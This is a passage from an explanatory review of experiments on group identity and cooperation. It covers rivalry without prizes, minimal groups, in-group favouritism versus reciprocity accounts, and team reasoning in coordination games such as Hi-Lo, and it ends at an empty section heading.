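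These results are better evidence for group identity than the discussion experiments are, because promises cannot explain them. They don't entirely rule out a strategic explanation, since people who share a lottery may also expect more restraint from each other.

### Rivalry with no prize

Competition between groups can also turn individuals into a team, but most experiments on it pay the winners, which gives people a selfish reason to cooperate. In *Unity Through Rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen removed the prize. They had 94 people in Nice play several repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a new partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32 points and mutual defection 25, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned 50 and left the cooperator with 12. After each round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing.

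In half the sessions, each pair also competed against another pair to earn the higher combined total. Players learned at the end of each repeated game whether their pair had won, and knew that winning paid nothing. Cooperation helped a pair win, because a pair earned 64 points per round if both players cooperated, 62 if only one did, and 50 if neither did.

| Rate of cooperation | No rivalry | Rivalry |
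|---|---|---|
| First rounds, whole session | 39% | 55% |
| All rounds, whole session | 31% | 36% |
| First rounds, last quarter of decisions | 36% | 57% |
| All rounds, last quarter of decisions | 29% | 39% |

Rivalry made people more likely to begin by cooperating, but the difference across all rounds of the session was not statistically significant. As people gained experience, first-round cooperation declined among those without rivals and stayed roughly level among those with them, so the effect of rivalry grew.

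Stringhi and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used late in the session. Rivalry reduced the share who always defected from 38 to 23 per cent and raised the share using "Grim" from 6 to 19 per cent. People using Grim cooperate until their partner defects, then defect in every later round. Rivalry therefore made more people willing to start cooperating if their partner did too, but it did not make them more forgiving.

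The researchers explain this by assuming that people enjoy winning. With these payoffs, self-interested players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 72 per cent, but cooperation is the safer choice (risk-dominant) only above about 82 per cent. The actual chance was between these thresholds. Even a small pleasure in winning lowers both and could make cooperation the safer choice.

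But they did not measure this pleasure separately from the cooperation it is supposed to explain, and they acknowledge that a model based on group identity can make similar predictions. The evidence is also less precise than it looks, because there were only three sessions of each kind, and the main statistical tests accounted for repeated choices by the same person but not for people in the same session playing with one another.

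### Measuring identity during the game

*Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2025) tracked how attached people felt to their group as they played, which none of the experiments above did. In the study, 171 online groups of six played for 20 rounds. Each group of six was called "Allshire" and divided into two local groups of three. In each round, a player could keep one coin or invest it in a pot. If at least four of the six invested in the Allshire pot, all six received two coins. If at least two members of a local group invested in its pot, all three members received two coins.

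The researchers compared three versions of the game, with 57 groups in each.

| | Allshire pot only | Both kinds of pot, equal rewards | Both kinds of pot, Allshire reward raised to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in Allshire | 68% | 45% | 61% |
| Invested in own local group | not possible | 27% | 12% |
| Kept the coin | 32% | 28% | 27% |

Adding local pots drew money away from Allshire, and raising the Allshire reward brought much of it back. Neither change significantly affected how many people kept their coin. The incentives therefore influenced which group people cooperated with more than they influenced whether people cooperated.

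Before the game and after every fifth round, the researchers measured identity by asking people to drag a circle marked "Me" towards a circle for each group, and scored its position from 0 to 100. People who initially felt closer to Allshire than to their local group were more likely to choose the Allshire pot in the first round, and a 10-point difference raised the odds by about a third. This is evidence that identity helps people choose between groups, but it doesn't show that identity makes them willing to give.

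Attachment to all the groups declined over the game, as did success in reaching the Allshire target, but people felt closer to Allshire or to their local group when it had met its target more often. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that identity works as a form of conditional cooperation, in which people become more attached to groups that reward their trust and less attached to those that don't. However, the researchers assigned neither identity nor success at random, so something else, such as a few reliable members, could have increased both.

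Pilgrim and colleagues did assign the payoffs at random, and the payoffs seem to have affected identity before anyone played. People who knew that only the Allshire pot existed gave the other local group an average score of 63. When local pots were available, the average was 47 or 50. The comparison was not planned, but it suggests that people felt less connected to the other local group as soon as its members had a reason to invest elsewhere.

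## Experiments on favouring one's own group

People in the experiments just described may have cooperated because they cared about their group, or because they expected its other members to cooperate too. These motives usually occur together. Psychologists have tried to separate them by creating groups whose members have almost nothing in common and controlling what the members know about each other. Their experiments are the most direct way to test the strategic account against the social-cognitive one.

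### Minimal groups

In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues published experiments on teenage boys from a school in Bristol. In one, each boy said which of several paintings he preferred. The researchers then told him he belonged to the group that liked Paul Klee or the group that liked Wassily Kandinsky, although they had assigned him at random. Sitting alone, he divided points worth small sums of money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not give himself points, but at the end he would receive whatever the others had given him.

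The boys chose from fixed combinations of points, and their choices showed what they were aiming for. One set had 13 combinations, including these three.

| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a member of the boy's own group | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Points for a member of the other group | 1 | 13 | 25 |

Each combination gave the insider one more point than the combination before it, and the outsider two more. A boy who wanted as much as possible for his own group should have chosen the last combination, which also gave the most points in total. Many choices split the points almost equally, but they leaned towards the first combination. The boys tended to accept fewer points for the insider to keep him ahead of the outsider.

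Tajfel and Turner explained this by the wish for a positive social identity. People feel better about themselves when their group compares well with others, and these groups could only be compared by their points. Group membership changes what people want, whether they want their group to come out ahead or simply care more about its members.

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought that dividing the boys into groups changed what they expected from each other. Each boy's points depended on the others, so he had reason to favour members of his own group if he assumed that they would favour him. In 1993 David Karp, Yamagishi and others tested this by telling some participants that they would receive a fixed sum however the others divided the points. Those participants did not favour their own group.

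Yamagishi called his theory bounded generalized reciprocity because it describes indirect reciprocity that stops at the group's boundary. In *The group heuristic*, he argues that only humans exchange favours indirectly, and that a mental shortcut sustains this exchange. People assume by default that their group is a system for exchanging favours in this way, and they help its members in order to belong to that system. The theory explains why people favour insiders, but it does not explain as easily why they would give an insider fewer points just to widen the gap with an outsider.

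### What the partner knows

Yamagishi and his colleagues developed a more precise test that varies who knows about the shared group. Suppose Anna and Ben both belong to the Klee group and play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Under common knowledge, both know they share a group. Under unilateral knowledge, Anna knows Ben's group and knows that he doesn't know hers.

If Anna cares more about members of the Klee group, she should favour Ben in both conditions, because he belongs to the group and benefits equally from her help in each. If she favours insiders because she expects something in return, she has no reason to favour him under unilateral knowledge. Ben has no reason to treat her as an insider, so she cannot expect him to be especially cooperative, and her choice cannot affect her reputation with him as a loyal member.

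Jin and Yamagishi (1997) found that people favoured their own group only when group membership was common knowledge. In *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (2026), Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues report that when the partner did not know about the shared group, people cooperated about as much with members of their own group as with outsiders. Mifune and Yamagishi found the same pattern among 92 non-students in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation* (2015).

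However, defection is dominant in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so expecting Ben to cooperate gives a selfish Anna no reason to do the same. Yamagishi's theory therefore needs a second assumption, that people who play with an insider treat the game as if mutual cooperation were the best outcome for each of them. Anna then wants to cooperate if Ben will, as in a stag hunt, so her choice depends on what she expects him to do. Imagawa and colleagues cite an experiment by Toko Kiyonari in which expecting cooperation did not produce favouritism without this change of goal.

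The theory is therefore only partly strategic. It holds that the shortcut exists because people who use it gain from exchange within the group, which is a strategic explanation. But it explains laboratory behaviour partly by a change in what people want, and social identity theorists could accept that.

### The evidence taken together

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined the results of many experiments on favouritism. They measured its size by *d*, the difference between average cooperation with insiders and with outsiders, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). Overall, *d* was 0.32. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person dealing with an insider would cooperate more than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time. With no favouritism, the figure would be 50 per cent.

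The effect was smaller, at 0.19, when the players' outcomes did not depend on each other, as in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. It was 0.42 in social dilemmas and other situations where each player's outcome depended on the other's choice. On the same bell-curve assumption, these figures correspond to about 55 and 62 per cent.

Favouritism was also stronger when the players' group membership was common knowledge than when only one player knew the other's group, and stronger when players chose at the same time than when one moved first. Both results fit Yamagishi's theory. Players who choose at the same time have to guess what their partner will do, but a second mover already knows.

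These results give some support to both accounts. The larger effect in games of mutual dependence suggests that expectations matter. A selfish dictator has nothing to gain from the recipient, so the effect of 0.19 that remains in dictator games suggests that preferences matter too. The evidence for preferences is not clear-cut, because a dictator whose group is known may still care what the recipient thinks. Comparisons between studies are also weaker than comparisons within one experiment, since the games differ in other ways.

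Balliet and colleagues also found that people favoured insiders more than they penalized outsiders. This agrees with Yamagishi's theory that outsiders are not part of the exchange. It is harder to reconcile with the Bristol boys' willingness to give an insider fewer points in return for a larger lead over an outsider, but the tasks differed. The boys were comparing an insider with an outsider directly, while a player in a social dilemma usually deals with one partner at a time.

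### When the partner has already cooperated

Expectations about a partner's choice cannot matter once a person knows that choice. In *Social Identity and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2006), the sociologist Brent Simpson used this fact to test a different theory, that people who share a group want it to earn as much as possible and its members to earn similar amounts. The table shows what this theory implies for a second mover in the donation game from the opening section.

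| First mover | Second mover | Payoffs (first, second) | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Cooperated | Defects | −1, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 3, −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Defected | Defects | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating with a first mover who has cooperated raises the total payoff and makes the two players' payoffs equal, whereas cooperating with one who has defected raises the total but makes the payoffs unequal. Simpson therefore predicted that sharing a group would reduce greed but not the fear of being exploited. Two experiments supported this prediction overall. Second movers whose partner had already cooperated were more cooperative with members of their own group than with outsiders.

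That result is a problem for the claim that people favour insiders because they expect more cooperation from them. A defender of Yamagishi's theory can reply that second movers who exploit a trusting insider may still damage their reputation in the group, even if the game ends there.

Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, answered Simpson with a dictator game. A dictator has no reason to fear exploitation, so Simpson's theory predicts that sharing a group increases giving whether or not the recipient knows the dictator's group. In Yamagishi's theory, giving to an insider is a "ticket" into the group's system of exchange, so dictators should favour insiders only when the recipient knows they share a group. Dictators favoured their own group only when group membership was common knowledge, as Yamagishi's theory predicted.

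Other researchers have found favouritism when people choose in secret. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour*, gave participants at a British university £18 and asked them to choose between lotteries for other people. The lottery that was better for the recipient was sometimes free and sometimes cost the participant £1 or £3. In public trials, the recipient would learn the decision and the participant's group if the researchers drew that trial for payment. In private trials, the recipient would never learn that anyone had made a decision.

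Participants helped members of their own group more than outsiders, and they helped everyone more in public. But favouritism did not increase in public or when the benefit of helping was larger relative to its cost. The pattern was the same whether the lotteries could win or lose the recipient money. The researchers suggest that people follow an intuitive rule of helping their own group, without working out whether doing so will benefit themselves.

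The secrecy in these trials was stricter than under unilateral knowledge, so the result counts against the idea that favouritism needs an audience. However, each study had only about 30 participants, which was enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a slight increase in favouritism caused by publicity. Participants also made decisions about both groups one after another, and a symbol on the screen showed the recipient's group each time. This may have suggested to them that group membership ought to matter.

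### Expectation and reputation

The knowledge test removes expected cooperation and concern for reputation at once, so it cannot show which of them matters. Researchers now treat them as separate hypotheses. The expectation hypothesis is that people cooperate more with insiders because they expect more cooperation from them, while the reputation hypothesis is that they do so because they care more about what insiders think of them.

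Early evidence for the reputation hypothesis was promising. Mifune and Yamagishi found that people who feared negative evaluation showed more favouritism under common knowledge. In an earlier experiment by Mifune and others, a picture of watching eyes made people more generous to insiders but not to outsiders. Tateishi and Imada (2026) review later studies in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* and find the evidence mixed. Yutaka Horita and colleagues did not replicate the link between fear of negative evaluation and favouritism, and several experiments found that concern for reputation increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders.

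In 2024 Imada, Mifune and Shimizu tested both hypotheses and found support for only the first. People expected more cooperation from insiders, which helped explain why they cooperated more with them, but concern for reputation did not matter more within the group. In another experiment, Imada and colleagues found that people expected outsiders to be as willing as insiders to gossip about how they had treated a member of their own group, so someone who worries about gossip would have reason to worry about both audiences.

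These results weaken the best reply to Simpson. If reputation does not explain favouritism, Yamagishi's theory has to rely on people expecting insiders to cooperate, and that expectation cannot explain why people still favour insiders who have already cooperated.

In the same study, Imada, Mifune and Shimizu found no link between favouritism and how strongly people identified with their group. This is a difficulty for social identity theory, because if people favour insiders because the group has become part of how they see themselves, those who identify most strongly should show the most favouritism. But Everett and colleagues' review cites studies in which people who identified more strongly with a group cooperated more, and stayed in a failing group even when leaving would have paid them better. *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism*, an experiment in 17 societies,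 also found more favouritism in trust among people who identified more strongly with their nation.

The type of group may explain the difference. People's attachment to their country varies greatly and has had decades to form, but few people can feel strongly about a Klee group they joined ten minutes ago. Small differences in their answers to questions about such a group may be mostly noise. *The theoretical validity of Social Identity Theory and the Bounded Generalized Reciprocity Hypothesis* (Nakagawa, Yokota and Nakanishi, 2015), a study of supporters of a Japanese baseball team, notes that most research on real groups had supported social identity theory and that little evidence from such groups supported Yamagishi's theory.

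People can also share one group and differ in another. Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*, gave participants two group memberships each and found that cooperation increased with each membership they shared with their partner. Expected cooperation explained only part of the effect. Favouritism thus varied by degree, whereas we would expect a sharper boundary if people simply divided others into those inside and outside a single system of exchange.

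### Judging insiders and outsiders

Tateishi and Imada tested another part of the reputation hypothesis. Models of stable indirect reciprocity require people to consider the recipient's reputation when they judge someone for helping or refusing to help, but earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people do this. Tateishi and Imada thought that people might do so mainly within their own group, where remembering who did what to whom would be worth the effort.

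Researchers divided 604 Japanese participants into Klee and Kandinsky groups and showed each of them 16 scenarios. In each, one person could give money to another, who would receive three times the amount. The recipient had either given money in all five previous rounds or refused in all five. Participants rated the potential donor's reputation from 0 (bad) to 100 (good).

People rated donors who refused a generous recipient about 16 points lower than those who refused a selfish one. This gap between unjustified and justified refusal was about the same when the donor and recipient were both insiders as when both were outsiders. Group membership affected only judgements of donors who gave. The bonus for giving to a generous recipient instead of a selfish one was 6 points larger when both people were insiders.

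This is weak support for the idea that reputation works mainly inside groups. The models depend on people judging refusals correctly, and group membership made no detectable difference to those judgements. The participants also judged strangers' decisions with none of their own money at stake.

When the researchers asked participants whether they would give money to each donor, their answers contradicted their ratings. They were more willing to give to a donor who had refused a generous recipient than to one who had refused a selfish recipient. Tateishi and Imada say they have no clear explanation, but suggest that a person who had given five times in a row may have seemed too generous, a trait some Japanese participants in earlier research disliked. Until someone repeats the finding with real payments, it is unsafe to assume that people help those they rate highly.

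### Holding repayment constant

Researchers can also test expectations by telling people what to expect. *Beyond Reciprocity*, a preprint on a line of research that Haque and Hackel (2025) presented at a psychology conference, describes three experiments with the trust game. An investor can send money to a trustee, who receives more than was sent and decides whether to return some of it. An investor who cares only about money should therefore trust whoever is most likely to repay.

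Before each decision, participants saw exactly how often members of the trustee's group had repaid. The researchers kept this rate the same for insiders and outsiders. For example, suppose trust earns 2 units if the trustee repays and nothing otherwise, and both groups have repaid 60 per cent of the time. Trusting a member of either group is then worth 1.2 units on average.

Participants still preferred to trust insiders. The preference was stronger when they believed the trustee knew about their shared group, even though the repayment rate stayed the same. The researchers conclude that people value cooperating with an insider for its own sake, and value it more when both know what they have in common.

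This undermines the usual interpretation of the knowledge test. Yamagishi and his colleagues reasoned that the partner's knowledge changes what people can expect, so any favouritism that depends on this knowledge must come from expectations. But in the trust experiments, the partner's knowledge increased favouritism even though the known rate of repayment was fixed, so it must be able to change something else, perhaps how meaningful the exchange feels. Favouritism that appears only under common knowledge could still come from expectations, but this pattern no longer proves that it does. The same applies to the difference between common and unilateral knowledge in the meta-analysis.

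The conclusion depends on whether participants applied the stated rate to their own trustee. Members of a group who repay 60 per cent of the time on average might repay more often when they know that the investor is an insider. Participants who reasoned this way would have been acting on expectations. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the rates applied to trustees who also knew whether the investor was an insider, and ask participants what they expected from each trustee.

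People may also prefer to trust insiders for reasons that have little to do with wanting them to prosper. Polipciuc (2022), in *Group identity and betrayal*, examines betrayal aversion, the tendency to dislike losing money through another person's disloyalty more than losing it by chance. If people find the thought of being betrayed by an outsider more unpleasant than by an insider, they may trust insiders more even when the odds and payoffs are equal, because they want to avoid that experience themselves.

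### Favouritism without a temptation to cheat

Imagawa and colleagues had participants play an actual stag hunt, so they did not have to assume that people treat a Prisoner's Dilemma with an insider like one. If both players chose A, each earned 200 yen. A player who chose A alone earned nothing, and a player who chose B always earned 100 yen. Anyone who thought their partner was more than 50 per cent likely to choose A could therefore expect to earn more by choosing A too.

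The researchers recruited participants online in Japan and told them all that they belonged to the Klee group. Each then played once with an insider, once with an outsider and once with someone whose group they did not know. In the first two games, both players supposedly knew each other's group. The table shows the choices and predictions of the 287 participants whose data the researchers kept.

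| Partner | Chose A | Expected partner to choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | 78% | 81% |
| Group unknown | 71% | 71% |
| Other group | 66% | 67% |

Participants who expected more cooperation from the insider than from the outsider were much more likely to favour the insider. The researchers also measured how participants preferred to divide money between themselves and members of each group. Differences in these preferences did not predict favouritism, and the link with expectations remained after accounting for them.

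This is good evidence that sharing even a trivial group leads people to expect cooperation. The link between expectations and choices is less informative, because in this game anyone who wants to earn money should cooperate with a partner who is likely to cooperate. The researchers asked for predictions only after participants had chosen, so some people may have adjusted their predictions to fit their choices. Because both players always knew when they shared a group, the experiment cannot show whether people would have expected as much cooperation from a fellow member who did not know they shared one.

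Participants also cooperated less with outsiders than with partners of unknown group, which Imagawa and colleagues had not predicted and say no existing theory explains. They suggest that the result could be chance. It may also be less puzzling than they think, because a partner of unknown group must still belong to one of the two groups. Participants who thought both groups equally likely should have cooperated at a rate midway between their rates for insiders and outsiders. That midpoint is 72 per cent, almost exactly the 71 per cent observed. If participants did reason in this way, the unknown partner was not a neutral baseline, and the experiment cannot distinguish favouring insiders from penalizing outsiders.

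### Expectations from daily life

People come to a laboratory after years of dealing with classmates, colleagues and neighbours, who often return favours and hear about it when someone behaves badly. A label such as "Klee group" may trigger habits learned in those settings, even when the instructions rule out any return. Favouritism in private, or towards insiders who are no more likely to repay, could therefore be left over from earlier exchanges that did bring returns. Everett and colleagues allow for this in their experiments, noting that behaviour that has benefited people in the past can become automatic.

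A preference seen in the laboratory may therefore still have a strategic origin, either in the individual's own past or in evolution. The disappearance of favouritism under unilateral knowledge is equally ambiguous. People may have stopped expecting a return, or they may no longer feel part of a "we" with a partner who doesn't know that they share a group. Social identity theorists can accept the second explanation, because they need not assume that a one-sided connection feels the same as a mutual one.

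Preferences and beliefs may also have a common cause. Everett and colleagues describe preferences that depend on the other person's apparent character, such as wanting to help those who seem kind. If people assume that members of their own group are better people, they will want to help those members and also expect help from them. Measured expectations could then predict cooperation without causing it.

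Minimal groups have no feuds, stereotypes or established norms, which makes the effect of membership itself easier to see. Tateishi and Imada caution that these influences could reduce or replace that effect in real groups. Participants also bring to minimal groups what they have already learned about groups in general. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need to compare people whose everyday groups differ in how reliably members return favours. Much of the work on Yamagishi's theory has taken place in Japan, with participants who have probably had broadly similar experiences of group life.

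## Coordination games and reasoning as a group

The experiments on favouritism tested whether sharing a group changes what people want or what they expect from each other. Some economists and philosophers think it can also change how people reason, by leading them to ask "what should we do?", which is called team reasoning. Their central example is the Hi-Lo game, where neither ordinary self-interest nor concern for others seems to justify the choice nearly everyone makes.

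### One obvious choice and two equilibria

In Hi-Lo, two players earn 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they fail to match. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) describes an emergency with this structure. Three children are trapped in a burning building, two in one room and one in another. Two neighbours get in from different sides, and each has time to reach only one room. They can save the children in a room only if both go there.

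Both neighbours should obviously go to the room with two children. But both going to the other room is also a Nash equilibrium, and the only advice standard game theory offers each neighbour is to go where they expect the other to go. Both face the same problem, so neither can work out what to expect without already knowing what the other expects. Yet virtually everyone chooses Hi in experiments, as Gold and Colman (2018) note in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*.

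A player with no idea what the partner will do might assume that the partner is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo. Choosing Hi would then earn 1 on average, and choosing Lo only 0.5. Gold and Colman reply that this argument contradicts its own assumption if both players are rational and know that they both are. The partner could reason the same way and would then be certain to choose Hi, so the two choices are not equally likely.

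In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added the principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They considered this a temporary fix because it assumes what they wanted to explain, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

The puzzle concerns what rational players have reason to do, and animals can coordinate well without solving it. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, point out that honeybee scouts play a kind of Hi-Lo game when they return to the swarm from nest sites of different quality. Their dances indicate how good each site is, and the swarm settles on the better one. Bees can presumably do this without any idea of "we", much as chimpanzees coordinated in the low-risk stag hunt without signalling.

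### Why caring about others does not help

Social preferences can make cooperation rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Colman and colleagues use a version in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 1. If each player gives 60 per cent of the weight to their own payoff and 40 per cent to their partner's, cooperation becomes the dominant choice. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, less than the 3 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, more than the 2 from defecting.

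The same weights don't change the payoffs in Hi-Lo, because the two players always earn the same amount. If both choose Hi, for example, each values the outcome at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, as before. Two perfect altruists would therefore have as much trouble justifying Hi as two egoists. Disliking inequality makes no difference for the same reason.

Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, argues that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, social preferences usually make mutual cooperation an equilibrium without removing mutual defection, as when inequality aversion turned the game into a stag hunt. This holds for many theories and payoffs but not all. The players with 60–40 weights, for example, have no reason to defect. Hi-Lo is therefore a stronger argument than the Prisoner's Dilemma for a different kind of reasoning.

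### What a team reasoner does

A team reasoner ranks every combination of choices the group could make by how well it serves the group's aim. If one combination is best, the team reasoner does their part in it. Hi-Lo has four combinations, and the best is for both players to choose Hi, so each player chooses Hi.

A kind person who reasons individually still compares only their own choices, and which one is best depends on what the partner will do. A team reasoner doesn't have to predict the partner's choice in this way, but does have to assume that the partner is also reasoning as a member of the team. Team reasoning gives no clear answer if two combinations of choices are tied for best. Individual reasoning is the special case in which the team has one member.

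The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the two main theories of team reasoning, which differ on how it begins. Bacharach argued that it depends on framing, meaning the concepts a person uses to understand the situation. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, compare this to the drawing that looks like either a goblet or two faces, but never both at once. In his theory, someone who sees a problem as "ours" identifies with the group and reasons as a member without choosing to.

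Bacharach thought that people are more likely to see a problem as "ours" when they could get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, and less likely to when one player could gain by double-crossing the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both features, while Hi-Lo has only the first. This would explain why people disagree about what to do in the Prisoner's Dilemma but almost all choose Hi in Hi-Lo. Bacharach also drew on social psychologists' findings that people identify with a group when they belong to the same category, share a fate or meet face to face.

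Sugden thinks people choose to reason as a team for mutual advantage. A person who makes this choice still won't act on it without assurance that the others identify with the group and will reason the same way. A public announcement could provide that assurance, and so could long experience of others following a custom.

The two theories also differ in what sacrifices a team can ask of its members. Karpus and Gold describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, but if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A team that wanted the highest average payoff would tell one player to cooperate and get nothing, because the pair would then earn 5 in total instead of 4. Sugden rules this out, since each member must do better than they could guarantee alone. Bacharach left the group's aim open and thought that identifying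 with a group might explain why members of nationalist movements sacrifice their lives.

Sugden's later work allows a team to follow any custom that benefits all its members, even if another would be better. Both players choosing Lo can then be a team solution to Hi-Lo. This describes many real customs reasonably well, but it no longer gives the unique answer that made team reasoning attractive.

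His requirement of assurance suggests another reason why favouritism can disappear under unilateral knowledge. Someone who knows that their partner is unaware of their shared group has no assurance that the partner is thinking as a member of it, so they might stop reasoning as part of a team even if they never expected to be repaid.

### When the partner may not be on the team

Bacharach's theory also covers people who are unsure whether their partner identifies with the group. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator loses 3. Each player reasons as a team member with probability *p* and otherwise defects. The team wants the highest average payoff and is considering a plan in which any player who reasons as a member cooperates.

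| Who reasons as a team member | Probability | Average payoff of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | *p*² | 3 |
| One player | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 |
| Neither player | (1 − *p*)² | 1 |

The plan's average payoff is 3*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 3*p*² − *p* + 1. If both players always defect, they average 1, so the plan is better when 3*p*² > *p*, or when *p* exceeds 1/3. At *p* = 1/2 the pair averages 1.25, but at *p* = 1/4 it averages 0.94 and would do better to defect.

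When *p* is above 1/3 but below 1, some team reasoners will cooperate with a defector and lose 3. Bacharach accepted this, and it fits the mixture of cooperation and defection in one-off experiments. Sugden's team reasoners would not take the risk, because they cooperate only when they have assurance about their partner.

Team reasoning differs from caring about the pair's average payoff while deciding alone. With the same payoffs, an altruist who decides alone should cooperate whenever the partner is more than 1/6 likely to do so. Suppose a quarter of people are such altruists, who expect one another to cooperate, and the rest are selfish. Each altruist is then right to cooperate given what the others do, but pairs average only 0.94, less than if everyone defected. If half of people were altruists, cooperation among them would raise the average to 1.25, but they could all keep defecting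 if each expected the others to defect. Team reasoners avoid both mistakes because they compare plans for the whole group.

The threshold depends on the payoffs and the group's aim. In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a lone cooperator raises the pair's average from 0 to 1. A team reasoner who wants the highest average would therefore cooperate even with a partner who was certain to defect. A theorist can fit almost any rate of cooperation by choosing a suitable *p* and group aim, so a good test requires choosing both in advance.

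### Other ways to arrive at Hi

People might choose Hi without thinking as a team. According to level-*k* theory, also called cognitive hierarchy theory, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. In the simplest version, level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players assume that everyone else is at level 0, so they choose Hi, which earns 1 on average against a random partner. Level-2 players expect level-1 players to choose Hi, so they choose it too, and the same holds at every higher level.

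In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling instead emphasised salience, showing that people coordinate well on an option that stands out. Hi stands out because it pays more. According to social projection theory, people expect others to choose as they do, so they expect to earn 2 by choosing Hi and 1 by choosing Lo. Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed the theory of virtual bargaining, in which people imagine what they would agree to if they could negotiate, and then act as if they had agreed to it. In Hi-Lo the agreement is so obvious that they don't need to talk.

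Gold and Colman object that none of these theories shows that choosing Hi is rational. Level-1 players assume that their partners choose at random, which is rarely true. An option that stands out gives a player a reason to choose it only if the partner will choose it too. In social projection, players treat their own choice as evidence about their partner's, although their choice cannot influence the partner. Players are not bound by a bargain they only imagine, just as people are not bound by a contract they would have signed but didn't.

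These objections matter much less for explaining what people actually do than for showing what rational players should do, since people may well have mistaken beliefs or act on agreements they have only imagined. Virtual bargaining is close to Sugden's theory, in which people ask what agreement each of them would have reason to make if everyone were sure to keep it. The main difference is that Sugden also requires some assurance that the others will do their part.

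### Testing team reasoning

Ordinary Hi-Lo experiments cannot distinguish between these theories, because all of them predict Hi. Colman and colleagues instead used games with a single equilibrium and another outcome that paid both players more. Most of the 81 participants were students. In five of the games, they chose between three options for real money, without any story to suggest how they should think. The last column of the table gives the level-1 choice, which is the best option for a self-interested player whose partner picks at random.

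| Game | Chose the best option for the pair | Chose the equilibrium option | Chose the third option | Best against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third option |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 4% | Equilibrium option |
| 3 | 56% | 5% | 40% | Best for the pair or third option |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 6% | Best for the pair |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% | Equilibrium option |

In every game, more than half of the participants chose the best option for the pair. Level-1 reasoning could explain this in games 3 and 4, one of which had the highest figure in the table, but not in the other three. In game 5 the equilibrium option was dominant, so a self-interested player should have chosen it whatever the partner did.

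Between 76 and 88 per cent of those who chose the best option for the pair expected their partner to choose it too. They could have earned more by switching, which is good evidence against pure self-interest. The experiment is only weak evidence for team reasoning, however, because social preferences could also explain these choices. In game 5, for example, someone who switched while the partner stayed would gain £1 but cost the partner £3, so a player who cared about the partner's earnings might choose not to switch.

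The same participants also played games with a story attached, and the framing seemed to affect their choices. When the story was about two friends raising money for charity, 59 per cent chose the best option for the pair and 35 per cent chose the best for themselves. When it was about an online poker game, 22 per cent chose the best option for the pair and 59 per cent chose the best for themselves. Players kept their payoffs in both games. The payoffs differed slightly between the games, but the selfish choice harmed the partner more in the poker game, so concern for the partner should have made that choice less common there. The contrast fits Bacharach's view that a situation can prompt people to think as "we" or as "I", although people may also have followed different norms for charity and gambling.

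### The odd one out

Coordination games can distinguish team reasoning from both social preferences and simple level-*k* reasoning. Suppose two players each choose one of four cards, worth 10, 10, 10 and 9, and both earn the card's value if they choose the same one. The players cannot tell the three tens apart. If both pick a ten, they have a one-in-three chance of matching and earn 3.3 on average. If both pick the nine, they are certain to earn 9, so team reasoners should choose it. A level-1 player, however, expects the partner to choose at random. A ten then earns 2.5 on average and the nine only 2.25, so this player picks a ten.

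Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments with games of this type and got conflicting results. Karpus and Gold report that participants in Amsterdam mostly chose as team reasoners would, while those in Nottingham chose more as level-*k* theory predicts. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that other tasks in the same sessions had influenced these choices. The Amsterdam tasks encouraged people to pick the odd one out, while the Nottingham tasks left more room for picking favourites.

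This sensitivity to context is compatible with framing, but it also suggests a simpler explanation. People in Amsterdam may have got used to picking the odd one out and chosen the nine without thinking about the pair. Faillo and colleagues later asked pairs to coordinate on one of three slices of a pie, in 11 versions of the game, but the results did not settle the matter. Team reasoning predicted the most common choice in seven versions. Level-*k* theory could explain the other four and three of those seven.

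### Friends and strangers

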